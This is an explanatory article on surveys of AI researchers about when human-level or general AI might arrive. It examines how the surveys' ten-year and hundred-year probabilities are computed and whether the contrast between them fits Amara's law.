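# What AI researchers expect within ten years and within a hundred, and whether the difference fits Amara's law

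## The two expectations and Amara's law

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have answered surveys about the future of their field since the 1970s. For much of that time, few of them expected generally intelligent machines within ten years, while many expected radical advances within a hundred. Some readers take this as an instance of Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The comparison is natural because the surveys and the law both contrast the near future with the distant future, but whether it holds depends on exactly what the researchers were forecasting and what the law claims.

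### One poll of senior researchers

A small poll from 2016 shows the pattern most starkly. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, distrusted the surveys that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had used in his book *Superintelligence*. The AI researcher Toby Walsh gives one reason for this distrust in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). The largest group in Bostrom's own survey came from a conference on general intelligence, and people who attend such a conference may well be the ones who think it is near. Etzioni instead polled established researchers through the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In March 2016, it sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, members it honours for long and significant work.

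According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, Etzioni repeated Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty Fellows replied, including Geoffrey Hinton, Peter Norvig and the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

| Answer | Share of replies | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
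| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

None of the Fellows chose the next ten years, and three quarters thought superintelligence would come eventually. This fits at least the first half of the pattern. The second half is harder to find here because "more than 25 years" has no upper limit. A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have chosen the same answer as one who expected it in 2500, so the poll gives no figure for a hundred years.

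Each Fellow gave one answer, without a probability, so the zero in the top row also doesn't mean that they saw no chance of superintelligence by 2026. Someone who saw a 10% chance of superintelligence within the decade, but thought 2060 far more likely, would have chosen "more than 25 years", and the poll would not have recorded the 10%. Walsh thought the question too ambiguous and the answers too coarse to support many conclusions. He also noticed that if one treats the question as being about the year by which superintelligence is 90% likely, the replies look much like Bostrom's, even though Etzioni meant the poll as a rebuttal.

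Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, answered "more than 25 years", which some newspaper readers might take to mean "nothing to worry about". But he then wrote a reply to Etzioni with Allan Dafoe in MIT Technology Review, titled *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

### What the forecasts are about

Superintelligence is a higher bar than most surveys use. Public debate more often refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Definitions vary widely. Brooks (2017) reserves the term for autonomous agents that operate in the world much as living beings do, which would exclude a program that only answers questions, however good its answers were.

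Survey designers have mostly used their own terms, with the conditions spelled out. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the largest survey of AI researchers up to its time, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran in October 2023 with 2,778 respondents. The survey used two terms. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines, without human help, can do every task better than people can and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when the same holds for every occupation. For both, Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes only from being human, as with jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

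Respondents put full automation about seventy years later, although the two conditions look almost equivalent, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Surveys can also use the same term for different events. Walsh also wrote of "high-level machine intelligence", but he meant a computer that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, which is much less demanding than doing every task better and more cheaply.

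Whatever the event, a full forecast of its timing takes the form of a cumulative probability curve. For each future year the curve gives the chance that the event has happened by then. It can level off but it can never fall, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. The year in which the curve reaches 50% is the median year. In the 2023 survey the combined curve for HLMI passed 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so 2047 is its median year. (Respondents were to assume that science would go on without major disruption, so a world war or a long ban lies outside the forecast.)

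Two points on the curve matter most for the comparison with Amara's law. Write *P*(*t*) for the chance that the event happens within *t* years of the forecast. Then *P*(10) is the ten-year probability, *P*(100) is the hundred-year probability, and the gap is the difference between them:

gap = *P*(100) − *P*(10)

A forecaster who gives AGI a 15% chance within ten years and an 85% chance within a hundred has a gap of 70 percentage points between the two estimates. These figures are invented, but the pattern of a low short-term estimate and a high long-term one is familiar.

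The popular statement of the pattern does not quite describe a gap in this sense, though, because it compares two different events, *generally intelligent machines* within ten years and *radical advances* within a hundred. On the HLMI definition, general intelligence requires machines to master every task, so the last task they master sets the date. "Radical advances" covers many possible developments, and any one of them would count. If general intelligence is one of them, the chance of some radical advance by a given date is at least as high as the chance of general intelligence by that date, and probably much higher.

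The 2023 survey shows how much the choice of event matters. Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, building a payment website from scratch, and writing a new song that listeners could not tell from one by Taylor Swift. Respondents gave all but six of the tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. If such tasks count as radical advances, researchers expected radical advances within the decade. Part of the contrast in the popular statement therefore comes from the choice of event rather than the length of the horizon. Isolating the effect of the horizon requires holding the event fixed, as the formula above does.

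### Where the law comes from

Roy Amara (1925–2007) was an engineer who became a professional forecaster. He joined the Stanford Research Institute in 1952, worked on ERMA, an early banking computer, and later helped the computing pioneer Doug Engelbart with the proposals that led to Engelbart's laboratory. In 1970 he left to become president of the Institute for the Future, a non-profit that helps companies and governments think about the long term. Boing Boing's *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008), an obituary by a colleague, credits him with founding the institute's Ten-Year Forecast, which was still running when he died.

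In its usual wording, the law is that we "tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run", but expect too little of it in the long run. It is unclear when Amara first said this. The usual date is 1978, typically given without naming a report or speech, as in Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026). The obituary quotes the saying without a date.

The best testimony comes from Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara for well over a decade from 1984. His account appears in a footnote to a newspaper column by the science writer Matt Ridley, *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*. According to Saffo, Amara had voiced the idea long before the two men met, and probably first did so in a report from the 1960s or perhaps the 1970s. That range includes 1978, but Saffo does not single out that year. He believes he wrote the saying down in his research journals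 in the mid-1980s, but concedes that a private journal is not a publication.

The exact wording is uncertain too. In June 2001 Richard Dalton, also of the institute, emailed a correction to a newsletter that had credited the idea to Saffo. Dalton already called it "Amara's Law", and he added that people at the institute disagreed about the precise wording. Atkins (2001) reposted the email the following month in *Amara's law*. Amara was uneasy about the name. Saffo recalls that Amara regarded the saying as an observation and a rule of thumb, and felt no ownership of it.

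Amara had reason to be modest, because others had said similar things before him. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and one of the founders of modern computing, wrote in *Libraries of the Future* (1965) that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. Licklider called this "a modern maxim", so it was presumably already in circulation. Saffo traces vaguer versions to the early 1900s. He also points to Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* appeared in the early 1960s and who wrote at length about the lag between what people expect of an invention and how fast it spreads. According to Saffo, Amara added a crisp formulation and an explicit link to business forecasting. More versions appeared later. WIST (2023), a collection of quotations, lists one from the 1996 edition of Bill Gates's *The Road Ahead*, with two years as the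 short run and ten as the long.

### How Brooks applied it to AI

Brooks, one of the Fellows who had answered Etzioni's question, did much to bring the law into arguments about AI. He had taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-founded the robot maker iRobot. He had known some form of the saying for years, but in the slides for an earlier talk, *Robotics*, he credited it to the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, a common mistake. He credited it correctly in a September 2017 essay on seven errors that lead people to mispredict AI. He listed the error that Amara's law describes first, as the only one that distorts every kind of prediction he discussed, from general intelligence to hostile machines.

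Brooks's main example is the Global Positioning System (GPS). The United States began launching the satellites in 1978 so that its military could place bombs precisely. GPS was first used operationally in 1991, but the armed services still distrusted it through the 1990s, and the programme repeatedly came close to being cancelled. The military did not generally accept its value until the early 2000s. By 2017 GPS was helping to synchronise the electrical grid, guide airliners, track parolees and show runners which side of the street they had run on, none of which had been part of the plan. Brooks tells a similar story about computers. In the 1950s people feared that computers would take over all jobs, but for thirty years they had little direct impact on most people's lives, and then they turned up everywhere.

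Brooks considered AI unusual because people had overestimated it as a new technology several times, in the 1960s, in the 1980s, and "again now", meaning 2017. He thought it most likely that people also underestimate AI in the long run, but argued that they were placing the long run far too near. General intelligence was possible in principle, he wrote, but much further off than most pundits believed. Brooks therefore endorsed both halves of Amara's law, but his argument relied mostly on the first, that people overestimate a technology in the short run.

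In 2025 he republished an old magazine column, Brooks (1988), in *AI*, with a commentary. The column had mocked two failed predictions. In 1949 Edmund Berkeley imagined machines that would serve as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. In 1962 the Stanford engineer Bernard Widrow expected people to teach computers in human language instead of programming them, and his hopes rested on a planned machine with about 1,500 adjustable weights. Brooks now conceded that both men had the direction right. Machines do take dictation and translate, and large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, write working programs. He still held that neither man had good grounds at the time, since success took decades of research by thousands of people and, in Widrow's case, more than a billion times as many weights. In 2025 he counted writing code among the more consistent successes of language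 models, though his 2017 essay had said that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. Progress in programming therefore came much sooner than the tone of that essay suggested, which is the reverse of a short-run overestimate.

### Two claims about effects

Amara's law consists of two claims. Let *F*(*h*) be the effect people forecast a technology will have in *h* years, and *E*(*h*) the effect it actually has by then.

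- **Short run:** *F*(*h*) is greater than *E*(*h*) when *h* is small.
- **Long run:** *F*(*h*) is less than *E*(*h*) when *h* is large.

Somewhere between the short run and the long run, the forecast must be about right. Ridley guesses that this happens about fifteen years out, and that people expect too much of the first ten years and too little of the first twenty. The law doesn't say how long the short run and the long run are, and people who use it choose very different lengths. Licklider and Gates count ten years as the long run, while Ridley and those who apply the law to AI surveys count it as the short run. Those who apply it to AI surveys also extend the long run to a century, ten times what Licklider had in mind. With so much freedom to choose the horizons, people could make almost any technology fit the law after the fact, so a fair test has to fix the horizons beforehand.

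Both claims contain *E*(*h*), which is what actually happened. A forecast about a technology is an overestimate or an underestimate only in comparison with that outcome.

Both claims also concern a technology's effect rather than its date of invention. Digitopoly's *Amara’s Law* (2026), a column by the economist Shane Greenstein, traces the short-run error to frictions that designers overlook, such as procurement rules and users' habits, and the long-run error to the way many small adaptations build on one another. In his examples, the technology usually exists before the wait for its effects begins. MP3 compression already worked, but the music business still took about two decades to reorganise around digital files. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, likewise blames many bad predictions on people who jump between the time it takes to develop a technology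 and the time it takes to deploy it.

The survey questions about HLMI concern its development rather than its effects. Respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption", which leaves out what the law is about. If HLMI became feasible in 2047, the 2023 median forecast would be correct, but people might still have badly misjudged what such machines would do to hospitals or wages in the years after. Grace and colleagues did ask one question closer to effects, about how likely a dramatic speed-up in global technological progress would be after HLMI arrives. The median answer was 20% for two years afterwards and 80% for thirty years, so the researchers surveyed allowed for a long delay between HLMI and its consequences.

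A defender of the AI reading could reply that this argument depends too much on one word. Licklider's maxim is about "what can be done", which would cover building a machine as well as using it, and Amara's own colleagues could not agree on his phrasing. That is a fair point about these sayings, and it would let forecasts of arrival dates count as evidence for or against a broader version of the law. But the gap, *P*(100) minus *P*(10), is the difference between two forecasts and does not include what later happened. It is unclear whether such a difference can bear on the law at all.

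## How surveys turn answers into ten-year and hundred-year probabilities

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the largest series of surveys of AI researchers, has never included a question about the chance of HLMI within a hundred years. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led the series since 2016. Half the respondents estimate the probability of HLMI by a given year, at most fifty years away. The other half estimate when HLMI will reach a given probability, at most 90%. The survey team calculates the hundred-year probability from these answers, along with the ten-year probability for the second group. The method of calculation and the wording of the questions can change both figures substantially.

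### From three answers to a curve

For each milestone, a respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. In 2023 Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half the respondents to a *fixed years* form, which asked how likely the milestone was within 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half got a *fixed probabilities* form, which asked how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. Each person kept the same form throughout, to limit confusion. For HLMI the last fixed year was 40 instead of 50, because an earlier survey had used 40 by mistake and the researchers kept it so the results would be comparable.

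The researchers then dropped 555 answers from 206 people whose probabilities fell as the years went by, because a cumulative probability cannot fall. They recorded an answer of "never" as 100 million years when the question asked for a number of years.

Three points leave most of the curve blank. To fill it in, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a family of smooth curves that statisticians often use for waiting times. Two numbers pick out one curve from the family: the shape *k*, which governs how slowly the curve gets going, and the scale *θ*, in years, which stretches it along the time axis. The chance that the event has happened within *t* years is then

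*P*(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) × ∫ *x*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*x*) d*x*, with *x* running from 0 to *t*/*θ*

The probability for a wait of *t* is the area under *x*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*x*) from zero to *t* divided by the scale *θ*, as a share of Γ(*k*), the area under the same expression from zero to infinity. It starts at 0 and climbs towards 100% as *t* grows. A computer searches for the *k* and *θ* that minimize the sum of the squared differences between this probability curve and the three answers.

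Take an invented respondent with the fixed-years form, who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 25% within 20 and 60% within 40. The best fit has a shape of about 2 and a scale of about 20 years. With a shape of exactly 2 the formula shrinks to something a pocket calculator can handle:

*P*(*t*) = 1 − (1 + *t*/*θ*) *e*^(−*t*/*θ*)

This is also the curve for two breakthroughs in a row, each of which takes *θ* years on average. For a hundred years, *t*/*θ* is 5, so *P*(100) = 1 − 6*e*^(−5), or about 96%.

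| Years from the survey | Respondent's answer | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 20 | 25% | 26% |
| 40 | 60% | 59% |
| 100 | none | 96% |

The gap for this person is 87 percentage points, but they supplied only the lower of its two probabilities. Suppose they also believe there is a 35% chance that nobody will ever build HLMI. Their true curve would level off at 65%, which is consistent with all three answers, and the gap would be about 55 points. The fitted curve would be the same, because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) fitted the same kind of curve to a 2019 survey. They warn that readers should be careful with the parts of the curve far in the future, because respondents may think HLMI could fail to arrive at all.

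The gamma curve can also miss the answers it is fitted to, because with only two adjustable numbers it generally cannot pass through all three points. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts and found that most fits were acceptable but more than 15% were extremely poor. One respondent had put a 90% chance on a milestone within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski attributes the poor fits partly to the squared-error rule, which treats a five-point miss as equally bad at 50% and at 99%, though near 99% it is a far larger change in the odds. When he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that hit all three points exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed. That is reassuring about the years the questions cover, but less so about year 100 for the fixed-years half, since beyond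 year 40 a flexible curve has no more answers to go on than a gamma curve does.

### Naming the year or naming the probability

People give different forecasts depending on which form of the question they answer, even though both forms ask for points on the same curve. In 2023 the combined curve for HLMI reached 50% after 34 years among people given fixed years, and after 17 years among people given fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in 2016 and 2022, as did Zhang and colleagues in 2019.

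Adamczewski's tables of the raw answers show it before any fitting or averaging. These are the median answers from 2023:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |

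Half the fixed-years respondents gave HLMI a probability of 10% or less within ten years. The median answers from fixed-probabilities respondents were five years for a 10% chance and twenty years for a 50% chance, which puts their ten-year probability between 10% and 50%. A gamma curve that runs close to their three median answers puts it at roughly 25%. The fixed-probabilities form thus produced a higher ten-year probability, even though respondents were assigned to the two forms at random.

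Full automation of labor is the most striking case at long horizons. A gamma curve with a shape of 2 and a scale of 94 years fits the fixed-years medians (0.5%, 2% and 10%) almost perfectly, and it reaches only about 29% after a hundred years. The median fixed-probabilities answer for the same event is a 90% chance within a hundred years. The 29% shouldn't be read as a survey result, because a list of medians isn't one person's opinion. But it shows how little the fixed-years answers constrain the hundred-year figure, and how different that figure can be when the same population answers the fixed-probabilities form.

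The hundred-year estimate for HLMI is better supported. About 85% of the fixed-probabilities respondents said the chance of HLMI would reach 90% within a hundred years, so their answers imply a hundred-year probability of at least 90%.

Nobody knows which form produces better forecasts. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) averaged the two in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, explaining that psychologists had documented such differences without settling which wording is more accurate. The later surveys also averaged them. One plausible cause of the difference is that each form hints at an answer. Asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% suggests that such a year exists, and a respondent who doubts it has to type "never" into a box meant for a number. Asking for the chance within ten years makes 0% an easy answer. If this explanation is right, fixed probabilities lead to earlier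 forecasts and fixed years to later ones, and what researchers believe could lie anywhere between.

The effect also appears when the question is about one job rather than all human work. For retail salespeople, the median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance of automation by 2043. About 85% of fixed-probabilities respondents put the 50% point in that year or earlier.

### Averaging people who disagree

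Each respondent now has a curve, and the researchers combine the curves into one aggregate forecast. In the main reports on the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, they did this by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities, year by year:

aggregate *P*(*t*) = (*P*₁(*t*) + *P*₂(*t*) + … + *P*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*

Averaging respondents' probabilities gives a smaller gap between the ten-year and hundred-year figures than taking the median does, if a few people expect HLMI very soon and a few doubt it will come at all. The first group raises the mean at ten years, and the second lowers it at a hundred. For example, if three respondents give ten-year probabilities of 40%, 2% and 0%, and hundred-year probabilities of 100%, 95% and 20%, the means are 14% and about 72%, a gap of 58 points. The medians are 2% and 95%, a gap of 93 points.

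In every case Adamczewski plotted, the median curve started below the mean curve and later overtook it. For HLMI, the mean of the fixed-years answers at ten years was 18%, and the median was 10%. For full automation by 2080 and 2100, he found one large cluster of respondents with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near 100%, so an average of around one half matches almost nobody's answer.

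The same arithmetic explains why two analyses of the 2016 survey give different dates for a 10% chance of HLMI. Grace and colleagues reported that chance within nine years, by 2025, while Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the same answers and got 2032. Both groups fitted gamma curves, but Zhang and colleagues didn't average the probabilities. They took the median of all the shapes and the median of all the scales, and drew the single curve with those two values. People with extreme views have little influence on this curve, so it starts lower and then rises faster.

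The two methods nearly agree on when the probability reaches 50%, giving 2061 and 2058, but they disagree about the near term. For 2025, Grace and colleagues' curve gives 10% and Zhang and colleagues' gives 2%. Both figures estimate what machine learning researchers in 2016 expected of the coming decade, and both come from the same survey, so the fivefold difference is due to the methods rather than a change in the researchers' views.

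Zhang and colleagues preferred their method because earlier research had found that it gives more accurate forecasts and because outliers affect it less. Whether outliers should count for less is harder to judge, since someone who gives HLMI a 60% chance within five years may be careless or may know something. Another popular method, the geometric mean of odds, gives extreme views more weight. In Adamczewski's example, one forecaster says 10% and the other says either 1% or 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is similar in both cases, at 5.5% and 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. He couldn't use this method on the survey because so many fitted curves are practically 0% or 100% in any given year that they would determine the result. He chose the median, mainly for convenience, and rated his confidence that this was an improvement as "very low".

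The published graphs can also make researchers seem to agree more than they do. The narrow band around the aggregate curve is the 95% confidence interval, which shows how precisely the survey measured the *average* opinion. It is narrow because there were thousands of respondents. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph.

### Every task or every occupation

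The forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) differs by 17 years between the two forms of the question. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moves the forecast by about 70 years, even though the two are nearly equivalent. In 2023, the aggregate forecast reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI, which is defined by tasks, and in 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL), which is defined by occupations. The gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

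Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the HLMI and FAOL answers differ. If the two definitions describe the same event, the difference is another effect of wording. But respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions suggest. The questions also differed in two other ways. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Before the FAOL question, respondents had estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated.

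The missing clause about disruption could make FAOL forecasts later than HLMI forecasts, because respondents who fear a disruption can count it only against FAOL. But this effect seems too small to explain a seventy-year gap unless researchers think such a disruption is very likely. It should also have made forecasts for automating truck drivers later, yet the 2016 medians were only 10 to 13 years, depending on where respondents had studied.

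The effect of asking about particular jobs first looks like a more promising explanation. In 2016, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years but the automation of AI researchers in 109. For those with degrees from North America, the figures were 74 and 124 years. These answers contradict the survey's own definitions, because HLMI means machines can do every task, including those that make up AI research. So the delay doesn't come only from the word "all" in "all occupations", since it also appears when people consider one demanding job they know well. When the 2023 respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was their own, computing and mathematics. People may find it much easier to accept that machines will do "every task" in the abstract than to picture a machine doing their own work.

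Grace and colleagues also used a third method that relies on neither definition. They asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. An area that covered a quarter of the distance in five years would, at a constant pace, cover the whole distance in twenty. The median projection was 19 years from the survey, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. This gives the earlier date only a little support, because an area such as speech recognition can reach human level while machines remain very bad at plumbing, and no particular number of areas reaching human level would amount to HLMI.

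Adamczewski responded by treating tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and pooling the answers, with equal weight for each wording. Together with the median and the flexible curves, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Individual views vary widely. The middle half of respondents range from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

Adamczewski argues for pooling mostly because readers given two headline dates pick one, and they pick HLMI. He looked at twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The date that circulates as the view of AI researchers is therefore the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question. Pooling corrects for that, but if respondents have two different events in mind, the pooled date of 2073 is the date of neither. Adamczewski concedes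 that a purist might call expert opinion on the matter undefined or unstable, and the contradictory answers about AI researchers are considerable evidence for that view.

The ten-year probability depends heavily on whether it is read from the HLMI or the FAOL curve. For the 2023 survey, the ten-year mark is 2033. The aggregate passes 20% in 2031 on the published HLMI curve but doesn't reach 10% until 2037 on the FAOL curve.

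### Who answers

These probabilities come only from the people who reply, and most of those invited don't. The response rate was 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could find who had published the year before in six leading AI venues. They had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies. They offered respondents $50 after a pilot showed that payment substantially raised the response rate.

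A low response rate biases the results only if respondents think differently from non-respondents. To check, the researchers looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and people from Asia were 84% as likely. Respondents to the 2016 survey were also more junior, averaging 8.6 years in the field compared with 11.1 for non-respondents.

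This distorts the dates only if the missing groups hold different views. Citations and years in the field made no significant difference to HLMI forecasts in either survey, but in 2023, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They were also less likely to reply, so the published date is probably slightly too late, by less than a year on a rough calculation.

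In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers argued that the 2023 survey leaned towards alarm, a kind of bias that public records cannot reveal. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part because many of the questions seemed to him to come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". To answer some questions, respondents had to assume that somebody will eventually build HLMI, which not every researcher accepts. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement much concerned with AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She suspected that people who reply get less email or strongly want to be heard, and are therefore more junior. She also objected that the six venues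 left out the main AI ethics conferences.

Grace replied in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because of the extinction questions. About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, having seen at most its first three pages. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about them little or very little, the median chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Grace also said it would be strange to spend $100,000 on payments that reduce bias and then feel obliged to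 the funders to introduce it.

Grace's reply is a strong defence against the charge that committed worriers produced the extinction figure, and its last comparison is the best part. It bears less directly on the dates, because the dispute was about risk and the reply doesn't compare HLMI forecasts between people who had thought a lot about the subject and people who hadn't. In the 2023 report, though, only 7.6% had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI might arrive, so people with a strong interest in the question cannot have made up much of the sample. Mitchell's guess about juniors was right, as the citation figures show, but juniors and seniors gave much the same dates. Her point about the choice of venues still stands, since comparisons within the sample can't show what people outside it would have answered.

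Dietterich objected to the assumption that HLMI will exist. A similar assumption affects the timing results, though the exchange didn't address it. The timing questions let people answer 0% or "never", but if a fixed-years respondent gives any probability above zero, the gamma curve for that person eventually approaches 100%. This happens even for a sceptic who sees a 10% chance of HLMI within 40 years and a 90% chance that it never arrives.

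Grace considers the survey's main weakness to be unreliable predictions rather than low turnout. Experts' answers change with the wording of the question, and they differ so widely that most must be fairly inaccurate. She still thinks the guesses are worth collecting, because governments deciding whether to speed up or restrain a technology already rely on some view of its future, and without a survey of thousands of researchers, that view often comes from the unstated guesses of a few officials.

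## What the surveys found, from 2009 to 2026

From 2009 to the spring of 2026, eight surveys asked experts when something like general intelligence would arrive, and every median year fell between 2040 and 2061. The median wait shortened from 31 years in 2009 (a median of 2040) to 18 years by the end of 2024 (a median of 2042). A ninth survey, from October 2026, points to much earlier dates but is far weaker evidence.

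In the table, "asked" marks a figure that respondents gave themselves, and "curve" marks one that the survey team read off a combined curve.

| Date | Respondents | Event | Near figure | Median year | Far figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2009 | 21 attendees of an AGI conference | AI passes a Turing test | 10% by 2020 (asked) | 2040 (asked) | 90% by 2075 (asked) |
| 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | Machines do most professions as well as a typical person | 10% by 2022 (asked) | 2040 (asked) | 90% by 2075 (asked) |
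| 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences | HLMI | 10% by 2025 (curve) | 2061 (curve) | – |
| Late 2019 | 524 authors from the same two conferences | Machines do every or almost every task | 10% by 2034 (curve) | 2060 (curve) | 90% by 2107 (curve) |
| 2022 | 738 authors from the same two conferences | HLMI | 10% by 2029 (curve) | 2060 (curve) | – |
| October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | HLMI | 10% by 2027 (curve) | 2047 (curve) | – |
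| October 2023 | the same | FAOL | 10% by 2037 (curve) | 2116 (curve) | – |
| December 2024 | 1,580 authors from the same six venues | HLMI | – | 2042 (curve) | – |
| December 2024 | the same | FAOL | – | 2098 (curve) | – |
| April–May 2026 | A standing panel of experts | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 25% by 2039, if it happens before 2100 (asked) | 2050, on the same condition (asked) | 80% before 2100 (asked) |
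| October 2026 | 103 researchers | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 22.3% said it already exists (asked) | – | 3.9% said it is impossible (asked) |

Only the last two surveys describe opinion in 2026. The others record what researchers used to think, and AI has changed so much since then that someone who responded in 2022, or even 2024, might answer very differently today.

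### Polls before 2016

The two earliest surveys relied heavily on people already working on general intelligence. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel polled 21 attendees of an AGI conference in March 2009 and published the answers in *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (2011). They asked about several milestones, including the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in a typed conversation. The median attendee gave a 10% chance that a machine would pass by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. When asked to assume a huge increase in funding, the attendees moved their dates by only a few years, so they apparently didn't see money as the main obstacle.

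*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a larger poll from 2012 and 2013. Bostrom used this survey in *Superintelligence*, and Etzioni distrusted it. The 170 respondents came from a conference on the philosophy of AI, two conferences on general intelligence, a Greek association for AI, and a list of the hundred most-cited authors in the field. Müller and Bostrom asked them by what year there would be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

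The last two dates match those of the 2009 poll exactly, although the event is different. The match is probably partly coincidence, but both polls also drew on people who attend conferences on general intelligence. The most-cited authors, of whom 29 replied, gave a median of 2050, which is presumably why Müller and Bostrom summarise the even-chance date as "around 2040-2050". About one respondent in six answered "never" for the 90% date, but the median would be the same if they had answered 2300.

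Both polls show the familiar pattern for a single event, whereas the popular statement of the pattern confuses the comparison by changing the event. The typical respondent gave the same event about a 10% chance of happening within ten years and a 90% chance of happening well within a century, so the two forecasts differ by at least 80 percentage points.

Müller and Bostrom also called their event "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which has caused some confusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, quotes their "most human professions" wording as the definition behind the 2023 dates from Grace and colleagues, whose HLMI is much harder to achieve. The different definitions also make it hard to compare the median of 2040 from 2012–13 with the 2061 of 2016. Researchers may have become more pessimistic in between, but a harder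 event and a sample with fewer AGI enthusiasts could explain the whole difference.

### Stable dates from 2016 to 2022

The AI Impacts surveys are much easier to compare because almost all the questions are identical across the first three rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. In 2016, the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* put the 50% date 37 years away, in 2059 or 2060 depending on rounding.

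The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues falls between these rounds, and its forecast of 2060 agrees with theirs. They wrote to 3,030 people, most of whom had papers at the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences, and 524 replied. They asked about a slightly easier milestone than HLMI, since machines had to manage "every or almost every task" that people can do now. AI Impacts warns that this difference limits the comparison.

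Zhang and colleagues' reanalysis of the 2016 answers allows a better comparison. It gave 2032 for the 10% chance and 2058 for the 50% chance, while their 2019 answers gave 2034 and 2060. Both dates moved two years later over three years, so the wait for a 50% chance shrank from 42 years to 41. By this comparison, the change in method accounts for seven of the nine years between the 10% date in the 2016 survey, 2025, and the one in the 2019 survey, 2034.

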